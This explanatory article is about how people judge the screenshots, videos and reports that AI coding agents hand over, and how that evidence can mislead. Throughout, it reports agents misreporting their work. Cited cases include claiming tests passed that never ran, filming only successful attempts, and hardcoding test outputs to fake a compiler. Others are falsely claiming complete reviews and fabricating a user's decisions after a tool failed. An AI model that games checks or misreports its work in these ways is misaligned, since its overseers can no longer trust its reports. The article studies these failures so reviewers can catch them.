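# Human review of the screenshots, recordings and reports that AI agents produce about their own work

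## What agents hand over when a run ends

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a code editor. People use agents to write and test software, gather information from websites and fill in forms, and they often do other work while the agent runs. When it finishes, they have to decide whether to accept the result. Since 2025, the companies that make agents have been trying to make that decision quicker by having agents return screenshots, short videos, lists of tests with ticks beside them or formatted reports along with the work.

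As agents do more work, it matters more whether a person can tell from their screenshots, recordings and reports that they did the job properly. Most of these products are for programmers, who usually work in pull requests, proposed changes to a software project that they submit for review before anyone merges them. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) reports that one dataset, AIDev, contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 repositories.

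### One run, from the instruction to the verdict

A run is one execution of a task by an agent, from the instruction to the final answer. In a hypothetical run, a developer at an online shop asks an agent to add a "cancel order" button so that customers can cancel orders themselves, and to block cancellation once an order has shipped.

The language model in an agent acts by producing requests, because it cannot open a file or press a button itself. The software around it, the harness, carries out each request and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next one. When the work happens on a screen, the results are mostly pictures. Peng's *Building Computer use for Cloud Agents* describes this cycle at Warp, a company that runs coding agents in the cloud. The model receives a screenshot and picks an action, such as clicking or typing. The harness performs the action and takes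 a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Many of the screenshots from such a run therefore exist only as input for the model.

For the shop, the agent reads the code that handles orders, writes the button and the function behind it, and runs the project's existing tests. Then it starts a copy of the shop, opens it in a browser and clicks through it. All of this goes into the trace, a step-by-step record of the agent's actions, the tool outputs and the reasons the model states.

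Traces get long: in Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent system used in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a trace contains a plan, a text description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots at regular intervals and a final answer. GitHub, the code-hosting company, keeps session logs for its Copilot agent but collapses the parts that helper agents produced, which users can expand. Warp also splits the work between agents. Peng explains that a separate agent operates the screen and sends the main agent a summary of what it did and observed, which keeps screenshots out of the main agent's working memory. An agent that tells a person how the screen looked may therefore be relying on another agent's description.

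The developer receives a few pieces of the run: a report with green ticks, three screenshots and a 40-second video. These are artefacts, meaning anything an agent hands over for a person to inspect as evidence of the run. The video shows the agent opening an order that has not shipped and clicking the new button, after which the order changes to "cancelled". The developer is now the reviewer, the person who decides after a run has ended whether to accept its result. She watches the video, skims the ticks and merges the change.

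The button cancels shipped orders too. Half of the instruction was about refusing them, and the refusal does not work.

The evidence in this package is genuine, though agents do sometimes fabricate it. The ticks stand for tests that ran and passed, and the video shows a real cancellation. But the agent never tried the button on a shipped order, so no artefact covers that case. Dautovi and Wu write that passing tests are only part of the reviewer's decision, because the evidence must also address the requirements of the change, the behaviour of the system, its interfaces and the logic that the author modified. They borrow the V-Model from systems engineering, which pairs each kind of design work with the kind of test that checks it. For instance, it pairs requirements with acceptance tests, and the logic of a single module with unit tests. Under this scheme, the instruction to the agent has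 two requirements, and no test is paired with the second.

An agent could arrive at this package by following reasonable directions. *Testing and recordings*, part of the documentation for Cognition's coding agent Devin, describes how Devin plans a test before filming it. The agent reads the change and the surrounding code, then identifies "the single most important end-to-end flow that proves the feature works". It adds other flows only for critical edge cases. For a cancel button, the obvious main flow is cancelling an unshipped order, and the agent must judge whether a shipped order counts as a critical edge case. Devin does send the user the plan before it starts, so a developer who reads it closely can object then, when one sentence is enough to correct it.

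### What the products attach, and who chooses it

The earliest of these products relied on text. *Introducing Codex* (2025), OpenAI's May announcement of its cloud coding agent, promised "verifiable evidence of its actions" through citations to terminal logs and test outputs. A reader can trace a sentence in the agent's summary to the lines of output behind it. OpenAI trained the model to cite its work this way and published the standing instructions it gave the model at launch. These require the model to run every automated check that the project's owners have listed in a file called AGENTS.md, and to cite only lines directly relevant to the words they support. The cited lines are therefore output from commands that ran, but the model chooses which lines to cite.

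Agents soon began to hand over screenshots too. In July 2025, GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now has its own web browser* (2025) announced that Copilot could try out a web application while changing it and put screenshots of the result in its pull request. That September, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) announced that Codex could likewise open a browser, look at what it had built, and attach a screenshot to the task and the pull request. By July 2026, GitHub (2026) had turned on browser tools by default for agents in the VS Code editor.

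Google's Antigravity, a programming environment from November 2025, produces artefacts throughout a run. Google's tutorial *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* describes the sequence. The agent drafts an implementation plan and a task list before it writes any code, then produces the code changes. At the end it starts the application, does some manual testing and writes a "walkthrough", a file that summarises what it did to verify the result and can include a screenshot or a browser recording. The user can comment on any of these artefacts, much as on a shared document, and the agent acts on the comment. For example, a user can comment on the screenshot to ask for an orange theme instead of a blue one.

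Video takes more tooling, and both the agent and software shape it before a person sees it. Pesok (2026), writing for Cognition in *Verifying Agentic Development at Scale*, explains that the tools that start and stop a recording are part of Devin's harness. The agent calls these tools and writes the notes on the timeline, which mark the start of each test and label each assertion as passed, failed or untested. Software then shortens the idle time between actions. According to Devin's documentation, it also zooms in on clicks and slows down around the agent's labels, such as "Feature confirmed working". The user gets a report with labelled screenshots for a quick look and a video with chapters for a longer one.

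Warp's recordings go through a similar process, except that the marks added to the video come from the harness's own log of the interactions, including the cursor's coordinates. Warp's *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings* describes the finished video as "not raw screen capture". The software removes the stretches in which the agent was planning or waiting on the network, and adds ripples where the mouse clicked and labels for the keys the agent pressed. A click ripple therefore records an event, whereas a label like "Feature confirmed working" records the agent's opinion of one, though both appear on screen as annotations.

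According to Warp's *Screenshots and videos in pull requests*, when an agent opens or updates a pull request, Warp automatically adds the agent's recordings and up to ten of its screenshots to the description, as private links unless the team chooses otherwise. If a user wants captures posted somewhere else, such as a chat channel, the agent receives links to everything it captured during the run and picks the relevant ones.

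Cursor, another maker of coding tools, gives each of its cloud agents a full desktop. In *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, Nelle and Robbins show an agent that added source links to a set of pages and then filmed itself clicking them. A switch kept the feature hidden, so the agent bypassed it to reach the pages and restored it before submitting the code. Another agent spent 45 minutes going through Cursor's documentation site and returned a recording and a summary of the features it had tested. According to Cursor's *Capabilities*, the reviewer can also take control of the agent's remote desktop and use the modified software herself, without setting up a copy on her own machine. In the shop example, she could open a shipped order and press the button.

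Replit's agent builds whole applications for its users. According to Replit's *App Testing*, the agent decides when enough has changed to test its work in a browser, enters mock data where the application needs it, fixes the problems it finds and offers a replay of the session.

In these products the harness captures the artefacts, but the model makes most of the choices, including which flow to try, when to film, which log lines to cite and what to write on the video. The reviewer can steer these choices beforehand by naming the cases she wants to see or correcting a plan. Afterwards she can also consult Cursor's transcripts, Warp's page for each run or GitHub's session logs. But she has to decide to look at those records, while the screenshots and the video are already in front of her.

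### The makers' case for artefacts

When Google (2025) launched Antigravity, it argued under the heading "Verify with Artifacts, not logs" that delegating work to an agent requires trust, but that "scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious". It said the agent should instead produce artifacts that let users check the agent's logic "at a glance". Google claims that screenshots and walkthroughs give users the "necessary and sufficient context" to review and validate the work.

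Google is arguing for its own product here. Its complaint about logs has independent support. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched twelve people use Magentic-UI, and nine found its text, screenshots and plans verbose, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. The claim that artefacts are "sufficient" has less support, because Google offers no measurement of how often people who review through them catch a fault. The cancel-order package is easy to read at a glance but leaves out the one fact that matters.

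Warp calls its agents' videos "concrete proof of the result". According to Devin's documentation, the goal is a short recording that makes a code reviewer think "yep, it works" and merge the change. Devin can also mark a test as failed, but convincing the reviewer is an odd goal for evidence, because a video of the wrong test could do it just as well.

Some engineers now run too many agents at once to read every full trace. Pesok has seen engineers run 10 to 20 Devins in parallel, and he reports that events, schedules and other agents now start more Devin sessions than people do interactively. Nelle and Robbins report that agents working on their own in the cloud create more than 30% of the pull requests Cursor merges.

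The makers also qualify their claims, usually in a less prominent place. In its launch announcement for Codex, OpenAI calls it "essential" that users manually review and validate all the code an agent generates. Devin's documentation describes the recording as a quick sanity check and refers users who want exhaustive coverage to ordinary automated tests. Pesok writes that Devin will "lie less about its findings" if it has to note what it expects just before each action. He thereby concedes that it sometimes misreports them, but he gives no figures for how often.

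### Accepting faulty work and rejecting sound work

Reviewers can accept faulty work, which researchers call over-reliance, or reject sound work. Researchers also measure the catch rate, the share of faulty results that reviewers reject. A high catch rate is not enough by itself, because a developer who rejected every pull request would catch every fault but get no use out of the agent. Designers of review tools hope reviewers will accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones.

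In practice, reviewers seem to make most of their mistakes by accepting wrong answers. In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed twelve people finished runs, with the trace summarised in one of three ways, and asked whether the agent's answer was correct. Depending on the summary, participants gave the right verdict 83% to 100% of the time when the answer was correct, but only 39% to 65% of the time when it was wrong. The study was small, and each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the comparison between summaries is unreliable. However, the gap between right and wrong answers appeared with all three.

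Wrongly accepting work also does more harm than wrongly rejecting it. If the cancel button had worked and the developer had rejected it out of suspicion, she would have read the code or asked for another test, found that the button refused cancellations when it should, and lost perhaps fifteen minutes. That mistake is easy to correct because she still has the work in front of her, whereas accepting the faulty button ends the inspection. The next person to notice the fault is a customer who cancels a parcel already on the van, or whoever at the shop has to explain the refund. By then, other changes may depend on the code.

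Wrongly accepting an agent's work is not always worse than wrongly rejecting it. If the agent is only choosing a colour scheme, a wrong acceptance does little harm, and where agents are nearly always right, needless rejections could waste more time than the rare fault. But artefacts exist to make acceptance quick, so if they distort a reviewer's judgement, they will probably make the reviewer too ready to accept. Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own search for information, also makes acceptance more likely.

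The developer also can't count on someone else to review the change after she does. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of coding agents at a fintech startup, cites earlier research in which most of the AI-generated pull requests received no human review. When a change does get reviewed, the report and the 40-second video may be all that a person checks.

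## What a screenshot, a recording or a report can establish

The developer at the online shop merged a faulty cancel button, relying on artefacts that were genuine. How much she should have trusted each one depends on who produced it and who chose what it would show. A sentence in the report and a line of test output can look alike but deserve very different amounts of trust.

### Statements, records, demonstrations and repeatable checks

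An agent's statement to the reviewer about its work, such as the shop agent's "customers can cancel an order until it ships", is testimony. Philosophers have long disagreed about when testimony deserves belief. David Hume argued in 1748 that we should trust witnesses only as far as experience shows that such witnesses tend to be right. Thomas Reid held in 1764 that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, so a hearer may start from trust. That is a reasonable way to treat a colleague. But nobody has shown that language models have a natural tendency to tell the truth, so it seems better to judge an agent by its track record, as Hume's argument suggests.

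In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with the records of the sessions behind them. They found that 162 of the reports (37.24%) made at least one claim that contradicted the records or went beyond what they established. The sessions came from developers who had volunteered to log their work in public repositories, so the rate inside companies may differ.

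Agents' reports seem to be more reliable when they admit failure than when they claim success, though the evidence comes from a small number of reports. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents to order, found nine final reports that the agents' own records contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure.

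A harness record is the log of a run, written by the harness rather than the agent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) rely on this difference in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. In one session they examined, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log held only file reads and searches through the test files, so no test had run.

A log entry often establishes only that the agent tried something. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a program that checks the work of agents that operate computers. They point out that an entry in the action log shows that the agent attempted an edit, whereas reading the file afterwards shows whether the edit was saved. Their program labels observations of the task's actual state "attested" and the agent's own claims and intentions "asserted". Asserted evidence can suggest where to look next, but it can never establish on its own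 that the agent met a requirement. By this standard, a log entry for a click on the cancel button doesn't establish that the order was cancelled, but checking the order in the shop's database would show whether it was.

The agent also influences what goes into the record, because it writes the commands. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that filtered the output of a code-checking tool down to lines containing "Checked". The filtered output showed only that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. The log correctly recorded what the command returned, but the agent had written a command that could hide errors.

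The 40-second video is a demonstration, because the agent chose which case to perform. US federal courts distinguish substantive evidence, which a party offers to prove a disputed fact, from "illustrative aids", which help a jury understand evidence or an argument. Rule 107 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since December 2024, covers these aids. Glover, Patel and Yu, in *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts*, give the example of a chart in a closing argument that showed where to find the hours a worker was owed for in payroll records. The chart was an aid to understanding the records, which were the evidence. Similarly, an agent's report that points to lines in a log is an aid to understanding the log.

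The term "demonstrative evidence" has been used for both illustrative and substantive evidence. The UNC School of Government's *Demonstrative Evidence* defines it as objects that played no direct part in the events at issue, and includes both kinds. The committee note in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* would reserve the term for evidence that proves a disputed fact by demonstration. An article in Colorado Lawyer gives the example of gloves of the same brand, model and size as those a killer allegedly wore, which could prove that such gloves do not fit the defendant.

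The shop's video is substantive evidence that one unshipped order changed to "cancelled" once. It is only an illustrative aid for the claim that the whole feature works, because it helps the developer picture the feature but doesn't show what happens to shipped orders. The committee note warns that a jury may mistake an aid for substantive evidence of the event in dispute, and the developer made much the same mistake.

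A repeatable check is one that the reviewer can run herself and that would give a different result if the claim were false. Here she could open a shipped order, press the button and see whether the shop refuses. She chooses the case and the conditions, and she does not need the agent's account. Agents can also write such checks for her, including documents that re-run them on request, but she still has to read what each check tests. Some work cannot be repeated. For example, if an agent has already emailed 400 customers, nobody can send the emails again to check them, so the reviewer has to depend on records.

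### Whether the evidence belongs to this version and this claim

Agents often keep editing after they test. If an agent records a video of a shop's cancellation feature and then edits the code, the video shows an earlier version of the program. In the part of *AgentSWE* where agents built something new, agents contradicted the records in six reports. In four of those, the agent vouched for code, or a path through it, that had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

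The mismatch can also arise after the code is finished. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that submitted a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health result was real, but it was for an older commit (an earlier saved version of the code), and the old process was still running.

A reviewer therefore needs to know who or what captured an artefact, when, and whether anyone could have altered it since. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes one way to record part of this. In its example, a session log records the commit it belongs to, and a separate statement cites the logs by digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. A reviewer could then confirm that she has the original log for the right version, but she couldn't tell from the digest whether the tests in it were useful.

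An artefact can also come from the right version but show the wrong thing. If the shop has a staff page where employees have always been able to cancel orders, the agent's screenshot could accurately show a cancelled order there while the customers' page has no working button. Yang and colleagues found a similar case. A user wanted the card for choosing a model to display the reason for an error. The agent instead edited a similar-looking list on the settings page, then reported that the reason would appear in the card. A picture of that list would have shown a real improvement in the wrong place. In cases like this, the page's address and the account in use matter more than the picture.

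Even on the correct page, the screen may not match the stored data. The browser might change the label to "cancelled" before the server has accepted the request, and if the request then failed, the warehouse would still pack the parcel. Sun and colleagues compared their program, which can also read files and databases, with a model that judged runs from the observations it was given. In Android apps, the model accepted 15.4% of failed runs and the program accepted 7.7%. On a desktop computer, the model accepted 27.9% and the program 13.9%. Part of the difference arises because the program reached no verdict in roughly a fifth of runs, which the researchers counted as rejections.

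Looking at the screen can still catch errors that reading stored data misses. *StructAgent* (2026) reports that checks of files and application data found evidence that screenshots missed, but that screenshots also showed some checks had matched an out-of-date value or a stand-in for the right one.

### How much a "cancelled" screenshot is worth

Suppose the screenshot does come from the current version and the customers' page. The reviewer still has to ask whether it could look the same if the work were wrong. The answer determines its evidential weight, which is how much more often an artefact appears when the work is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule turns that weight into a change of belief. In its odds form it reads:

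odds after seeing the artefact = odds before × evidential weight

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. All the numbers that follow for the shop are illustrative. Suppose the developer knows that agents get this kind of task right 70% of the time. Before she looks at any evidence, her odds that the run is correct are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Suppose also that a "cancelled" screenshot turns up in 95% of correct runs and 60% of faulty ones. Its evidential weight is 95 ÷ 60, about 1.58, so seeing one raises her odds to 2.33 × 1.58, about 3.7. That is a chance of 3.7 ÷ 4.7, or about 79%.

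Now suppose she tries the button on a shipped order, a check that passes in 95% of correct runs and 5% of faulty ones. A pass has a weight of 95 ÷ 5, or 19, so it raises her odds that the run is correct from 2.33 to about 44, a chance of about 98%.

| What the developer sees | Correct runs | Faulty runs | Evidential weight | Chance the work is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancelled" screenshot | 95% | 60% | 1.58 | 79% |
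| No such screenshot | 5% | 40% | 0.13 | 23% |
| Shipped-order check passes | 95% | 5% | 19 | 98% |
| Shipped-order check fails | 5% | 95% | 0.05 | 11% |

The screenshot and the check appear equally often in correct runs and differ only in how often they appear when something is wrong. A reviewer looking at a picture of a feature working rarely thinks about that second rate. The table also shows that a missing screenshot should worry her much more than a present one should reassure her, because an agent that cannot produce one has probably failed at something basic.

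The 60% covers every way the work could be faulty, including buttons that do nothing. If the developer's only worry is that the code might not refuse shipped orders, the screenshot is even weaker evidence. It shows an order that had not shipped, so she would be about as likely to see it whether or not the refusal works. Its weight for that question is close to 1, so it should barely change her estimate.

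She also cannot multiply by the weight once for each picture. If she has ten screenshots of ordinary cancellations, the same faulty runs that produce one of them produce all ten, so together they raise her confidence little more than the first does. Treating them as independent, each with a weight of 1.58, would wrongly take her from 70% to over 99%. The 60% can also change. If an agent can retake a recording until it comes out well, more faulty runs will end with a good recording, and a good recording will carry less weight.

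In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the reliability of agents' own checks, using ten agents that work through typed commands. They rebuilt the state in which each agent first had a complete solution, tested it with the official evaluator, and compared the result with the conclusion of the agent's own checks. The checks passed 90.25% of correct solutions, but they also passed nearly four in ten faulty ones. A pass therefore has an evidential weight of about 2.3, which is closer to that of the illustrative screenshot than to that of the shipped-order check.

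When an agent's checks found no error, its solution was right only 51.52% of the time. That figure is low partly because the tasks were hard, and only about three in ten of the first solutions can have been right. A pass of the same weight would raise the developer's estimate from the shop's starting point of 70% to about 85%. A pass on an agent's own test therefore means more on a kind of task that agents usually get right, and a reviewer who ignores the starting point will read too much or too little into it. The agents in this study kept working after their first solution, so 51.52% does not describe their finished work. When their checks did find an error, there really was one 92.65% of the time.

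The 95% and 60% for the screenshot don't come from such a measurement, so a developer would have to guess them. A rough guess is enough. She only has to picture a few ways the work could be wrong and ask whether the screenshot would still look right in each case.

### Tests that cannot fail and answers that nobody looked up

Some tests pass whether or not the code works. Suppose an agent tests that a shop's code refuses to cancel shipped orders, but replaces the order system with a stand-in that refuses every cancellation. The test would pass even if the shop's code refused nothing, so the pass is no evidence that the code works, although its tick looks like any other. Yang and colleagues describe a rebuilt plugin whose agent tested its start-up against a mock client, a simple substitute for the real service. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin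 should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported that start-up worked with a mock client and still had to be checked in the real program.

The expected result can also be wrong. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) lists ways in which engineers may trust testing agents too much, including accepting expected results that the agent generated without good support. The list is an argument without data, but this could happen at the shop if the agent read its own faulty code, saw that a shipped order changes to "cancelled", and recorded that as the correct outcome. The test would then start failing only when somebody repaired the fault.

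Agents sometimes present reasoning as validation without running a test. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) examined 1,129 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster, and 82.3% of them reported some validation. Where the type of evidence was known, 51.4% of the agents' pull requests relied mainly on reasoning about the code, compared with 39.3% of those by people. Such reasoning may be correct, but it is still the agent's own claim, with no measurement of speed behind it.

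Agents that look things up raise a different problem. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent how long a supplier accepts returns. It answers "30 days" and attaches a screenshot of the supplier's returns page, which gives no number of days. The model produced 30 because that is a common policy, and the screenshot proves only that the agent visited the page.

The answer may still be right. Some philosophers hold that a speaker can pass on knowledge only if she has it herself. Others, such as Jennifer Lackey, think it depends on whether her statement is reliable, whatever she knows or believes. On both views the owner has learned nothing he can count on, because the agent did not find the answer and had no other dependable way to get it. Yang and colleagues also separate support from truth when they code claims, so a gap in the support for a claim does not show that the claim is false. Kraishan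 and Jitkajornwanich found similar counts in coding reports, such as "modified 39 files", where the log contained a handful of writes and nothing from which anyone could check the number.

The owner can test the answer by looking for the words on the page that support it, which is quick if the agent gives him the passage. If the agent gives him only a screenshot of the top of the page, he may mistake the supplier's logo for confirmation.

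### What the evidence leaves out

To notice that the video doesn't cover shipped orders, the shop's developer needs a list of the cases that matter from a source other than the artefacts, such as her own instruction. A sharper or longer video of an ordinary cancellation would not have helped her.

This coverage problem appears wherever work has many parts. *StructAgent* describes an agent that had to fill in the host city for 21 conferences and claimed to have finished after filling in only eight. A separate checking step compared the spreadsheet with the full list, rejected the claim and kept the agent working until all 21 were there. In a case from Yang and colleagues, a database change had to create the same indexes for new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests passed and the agent announced that all tasks were complete, but the code stopped early for one kind of table and never reached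 the step that restores missing indexes.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents disclose gaps in their reviews. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, each with few enough files for the model to read in full. They counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in the remaining fifth it disclosed the gap.

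The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, against 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but readers of their reports would at least know that files remained to be checked. The researchers designed the five tasks to require thorough reading, so these rates probably overstate what happens in simpler reviews. They could tell which files an agent had skipped only because they had a fixed list of files and a full transcript of each run to compare with it. A reviewer who receives a report usually has to assemble both herself.

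It is hardest to show that an agent did not do something. A developer may want to know that the agent left the payment code alone, or that it emailed no real customers while testing. An action may produce a click to film or an output line to quote, but the only evidence of inaction is the lack of an entry in some record. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the record was to catch the action. Suppose a log catches 95% of edits to the payment code and never records an edit that didn't happen. An empty log is then 20 times as likely if the agent left the code alone as if it edited it. If the log catches only half of the edits, an empty log is only twice as likely. A video of the cancel button would look the same whether or not the agent had edited the payment code.

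About 5% of the claims in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's reports said that the agent had not done something, such as "I did not modify the config". They counted such a claim as supported when no log entry touched the file it named. That works for edits that name their target, but it can miss a command that rewrites every file in a folder without naming them. For code, comparing the files before and after the run is safer. That comparison wouldn't show an email sent to a real customer, so the reviewer would need the mail server's records, which the agent is unlikely to provide unprompted.

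For the same reason, the trace would have been of limited help to the shop's developer. It does prove that the agent never tried the button on a shipped order, but only because it has no entry for that test. To notice the gap, she would have to search the trace for shipped orders, and if she thought to do that, she could press the button on one herself.

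## How evidence comes to misrepresent a run

A customer cancels an order that has already shipped, and the developer sends the agent back to fix the cancel button. This time she asks for a video of the shop refusing to cancel a shipped order. The agent returns a video that shows the order page, a click, and the message "This order can no longer be cancelled".

The refusal may still not work. The same video could result from an honest error, or it could be stale, selective, staged or fabricated, and the developer could not tell which by watching it. These cases differ in what the agent did before she received the video, so each needs its own check.

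| Case | What happened at the shop | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The agent filmed an order that it took to be shipped. The order belonged to a closed account, and the shop refused for that reason. | The order's entry in the database |
| Stale evidence | The refusal worked when the agent filmed it. The agent then tidied the code and broke it. | The version of the code in the video, compared with the version submitted |
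| Selective evidence | The refusal works some of the time. The agent filmed four attempts and kept a good one. | A list of every attempt and its result |
| Staged evidence | The agent wrote code that refuses only the order number it used in the test. | The same check on an order that the agent did not choose |
| Fabrication | The agent never tried to cancel a shipped order. It made a page with the message on it and filmed that. | The harness's log, which has no cancellation request |

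### Mistakes and out-of-date evidence

An agent makes an honest error when it has some basis for a claim but draws the wrong conclusion from it. The resulting report reads like a correct one because the agent treats both as true. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied real coding sessions for Transluce, which builds tools for analysing what agents do. A language model judged the sessions, and the worked examples in its instructions show how a reasonable guess can end up in a report as a test result.

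In one example, a user complained that a new "Memories" link was missing from a dashboard. The agent found that the code had never gone live, deployed it, and tested the service behind the link with real requests. It also requested the dashboard page but got a sign-in screen, and correctly concluded that it was not logged in. Its summary still listed the link under "Verified working". The link was probably there, since the agent had written it and the deployment had succeeded, but the agent had only inferred this, while it had tested the items next to it on the list. A reviewer could find the untested item by asking which output supports each one, or by looking at the dashboard.

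Transluce allows for a mistake only when the run contains something the agent could have misinterpreted, such as a log line or a partial result. If the run contains no source for a reported value, the judge treats the value as fabricated.

Stale evidence is harder to doubt because the artefact accurately shows an earlier version. The "deployed and healthy" service that Yang and colleagues describe is one example. Even a trivial-looking edit can make an artefact out of date, as when the shop's agent broke the refusal just by tidying up.

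### Keeping the best of several attempts

Selection can mislead even when every recording is genuine. Suppose a shop's software should refuse to cancel an order after the parcel has left, but does so only 60% of the time, because it checks with the warehouse and lets the cancellation through when the reply is slow. The agent records four attempts and keeps a good one. If the attempts are independent, all four fail about 2.6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so the agent gets a clean video about 97% of the time.

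If a feature works with probability p and the agent makes n attempts, the chance of at least one clean video is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares this chance with what the developer would see if the agent had filmed only once or had shown her all four attempts.

| How often the refusal works | One attempt is clean | Best of four is clean | All four are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 59% | 0.2% |
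| 60% | 60% | 97% | 13% |
| 95% | 95% | over 99.9% | 81% |

Suppose the developer wants to know whether the refusal works 95% of the time or only 60%. A clean video of the only attempt has an evidential weight of 95 ÷ 60, or about 1.58, meaning it is that many times as likely if the refusal works 95% of the time. If the agent films four attempts and shows her only the best, the weight is about 1.03, and she learns almost nothing. If it shows her all four and all are clean, the weight is about 6.3, though the agent did the same filming. Had one of the four failed, that result would be about twice as likely with the unreliable version (35% against 17%), and she would have reason to look further.

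A video doesn't show how many attempts came before it. Repeated attempts aren't a sign of bad faith, because agents find and fix faults by trying again. An agent is right to discard recordings made before its last code change, since they show an older version. But discarded recordings made after that change are evidence about the code it submitted, so the developer needs the number of attempts since the last edit, including the failures.

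Research agents, which design and run experiments and write up the results, can misrepresent their work by reporting only their best scores. If chance makes scores from repeated training runs vary with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will on average be about three points above the typical one, even though nothing has improved. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned the selection in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. When the evaluation removed the selection that broke the task's rules, little of the claimed improvement remained.

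Sometimes the software around the model selects which results to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that take a project from hypothesis to finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that no model could have met in training, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes. Both systems chose which experiments to report with an internal scoring step that had access to results on the test set, the data that researchers hold back for the final measurement. This step gave higher scores to experiments that did well on the test set, even when their training or validation results were weak. The selection could therefore happen without the model deciding to hide anything.

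Both systems also sometimes generated their own data, or used only part of the data they had, without mentioning it in the paper. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports a talk in which Shah said that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. The study's key findings are milder. The systems did not look at the test data while developing their methods, they did the opposite of cherry-picking by avoiding the benchmarks on which their own methods did well, and the researchers found no evidence that they deliberately misused metrics.

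Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah also had a language model audit the systems' work for such faults. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

### Staged results

Staged evidence shows something that really happened, under conditions the agent set up to make it happen. Staging is often legitimate. For example, a test copy of a shop needs invented customers. Staging misleads when the reviewer mistakes the mock for the real thing, or when the program contains the answers to its own test.

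In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. They withheld a second set of tests that checked the same features in combination and added no new requirements. The gap between the two pass rates shows how much the visible tests overstate the quality of the agents' code.

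One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agent put the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. It then wrote a program that recognised each test program and printed the stored output. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software directing the run chose between candidates by their visible scores, so it kept the table and discarded the real compiler. A reviewer comparing the two reports on the visible tests would have made the same choice.

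This kind of trick fails on the first input the agent has not seen, so the developer at the shop could expose it by trying a different shipped order. She could also find it by reading the code, but agents provide test reports largely so that she doesn't have to.

Agents in SpecBench rarely used deliberate tricks. More often, they built features that worked separately but failed together. For a database, one agent wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and each part passed its tests. But the parts did not share information, so a query that used all three failed. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call the gap between these results "reward hacking", meaning that the agent optimised the measure instead of the goal, but they don't regard the database as a deliberate cheat. An agent that could not build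 the whole system would leave the same gap, so the gap is better read as a measure of how misleading a passing test report can be.

The score on visible tests can be very misleading when the program is big. The largest gap between visible and held-out scores was 21 percentage points where the reference solution was under 10,000 lines, and 100 points where it was above 25,000. More thorough visible tests helped in some tasks and not in others. Adding tests that combined features cut the gap for the database from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points for the compiler. The held-out tests are also finite, so even a small gap does not prove that a program is correct.

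### Fabrication

An agent fabricates when it reports something for which it had no source. In one of Transluce's examples, a user had started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to interview them and record their decisions for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions failed, returning an empty answer to all sixteen calls. Each time, the agent reasoned as if the user had chosen a specific option. It then saved a file of decisions to the project and presented a summary of a dozen of them. The user replied that they were confused, because nobody had asked them anything.

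The file was specific and complete and showed no sign of the failed calls, so it would have looked fine to anyone but the user, who knew that the interview had never taken place. The empty answers appeared only in the log. To detect a fabrication, a reviewer has to look for the source of a value and find that nothing in the run could have produced it.

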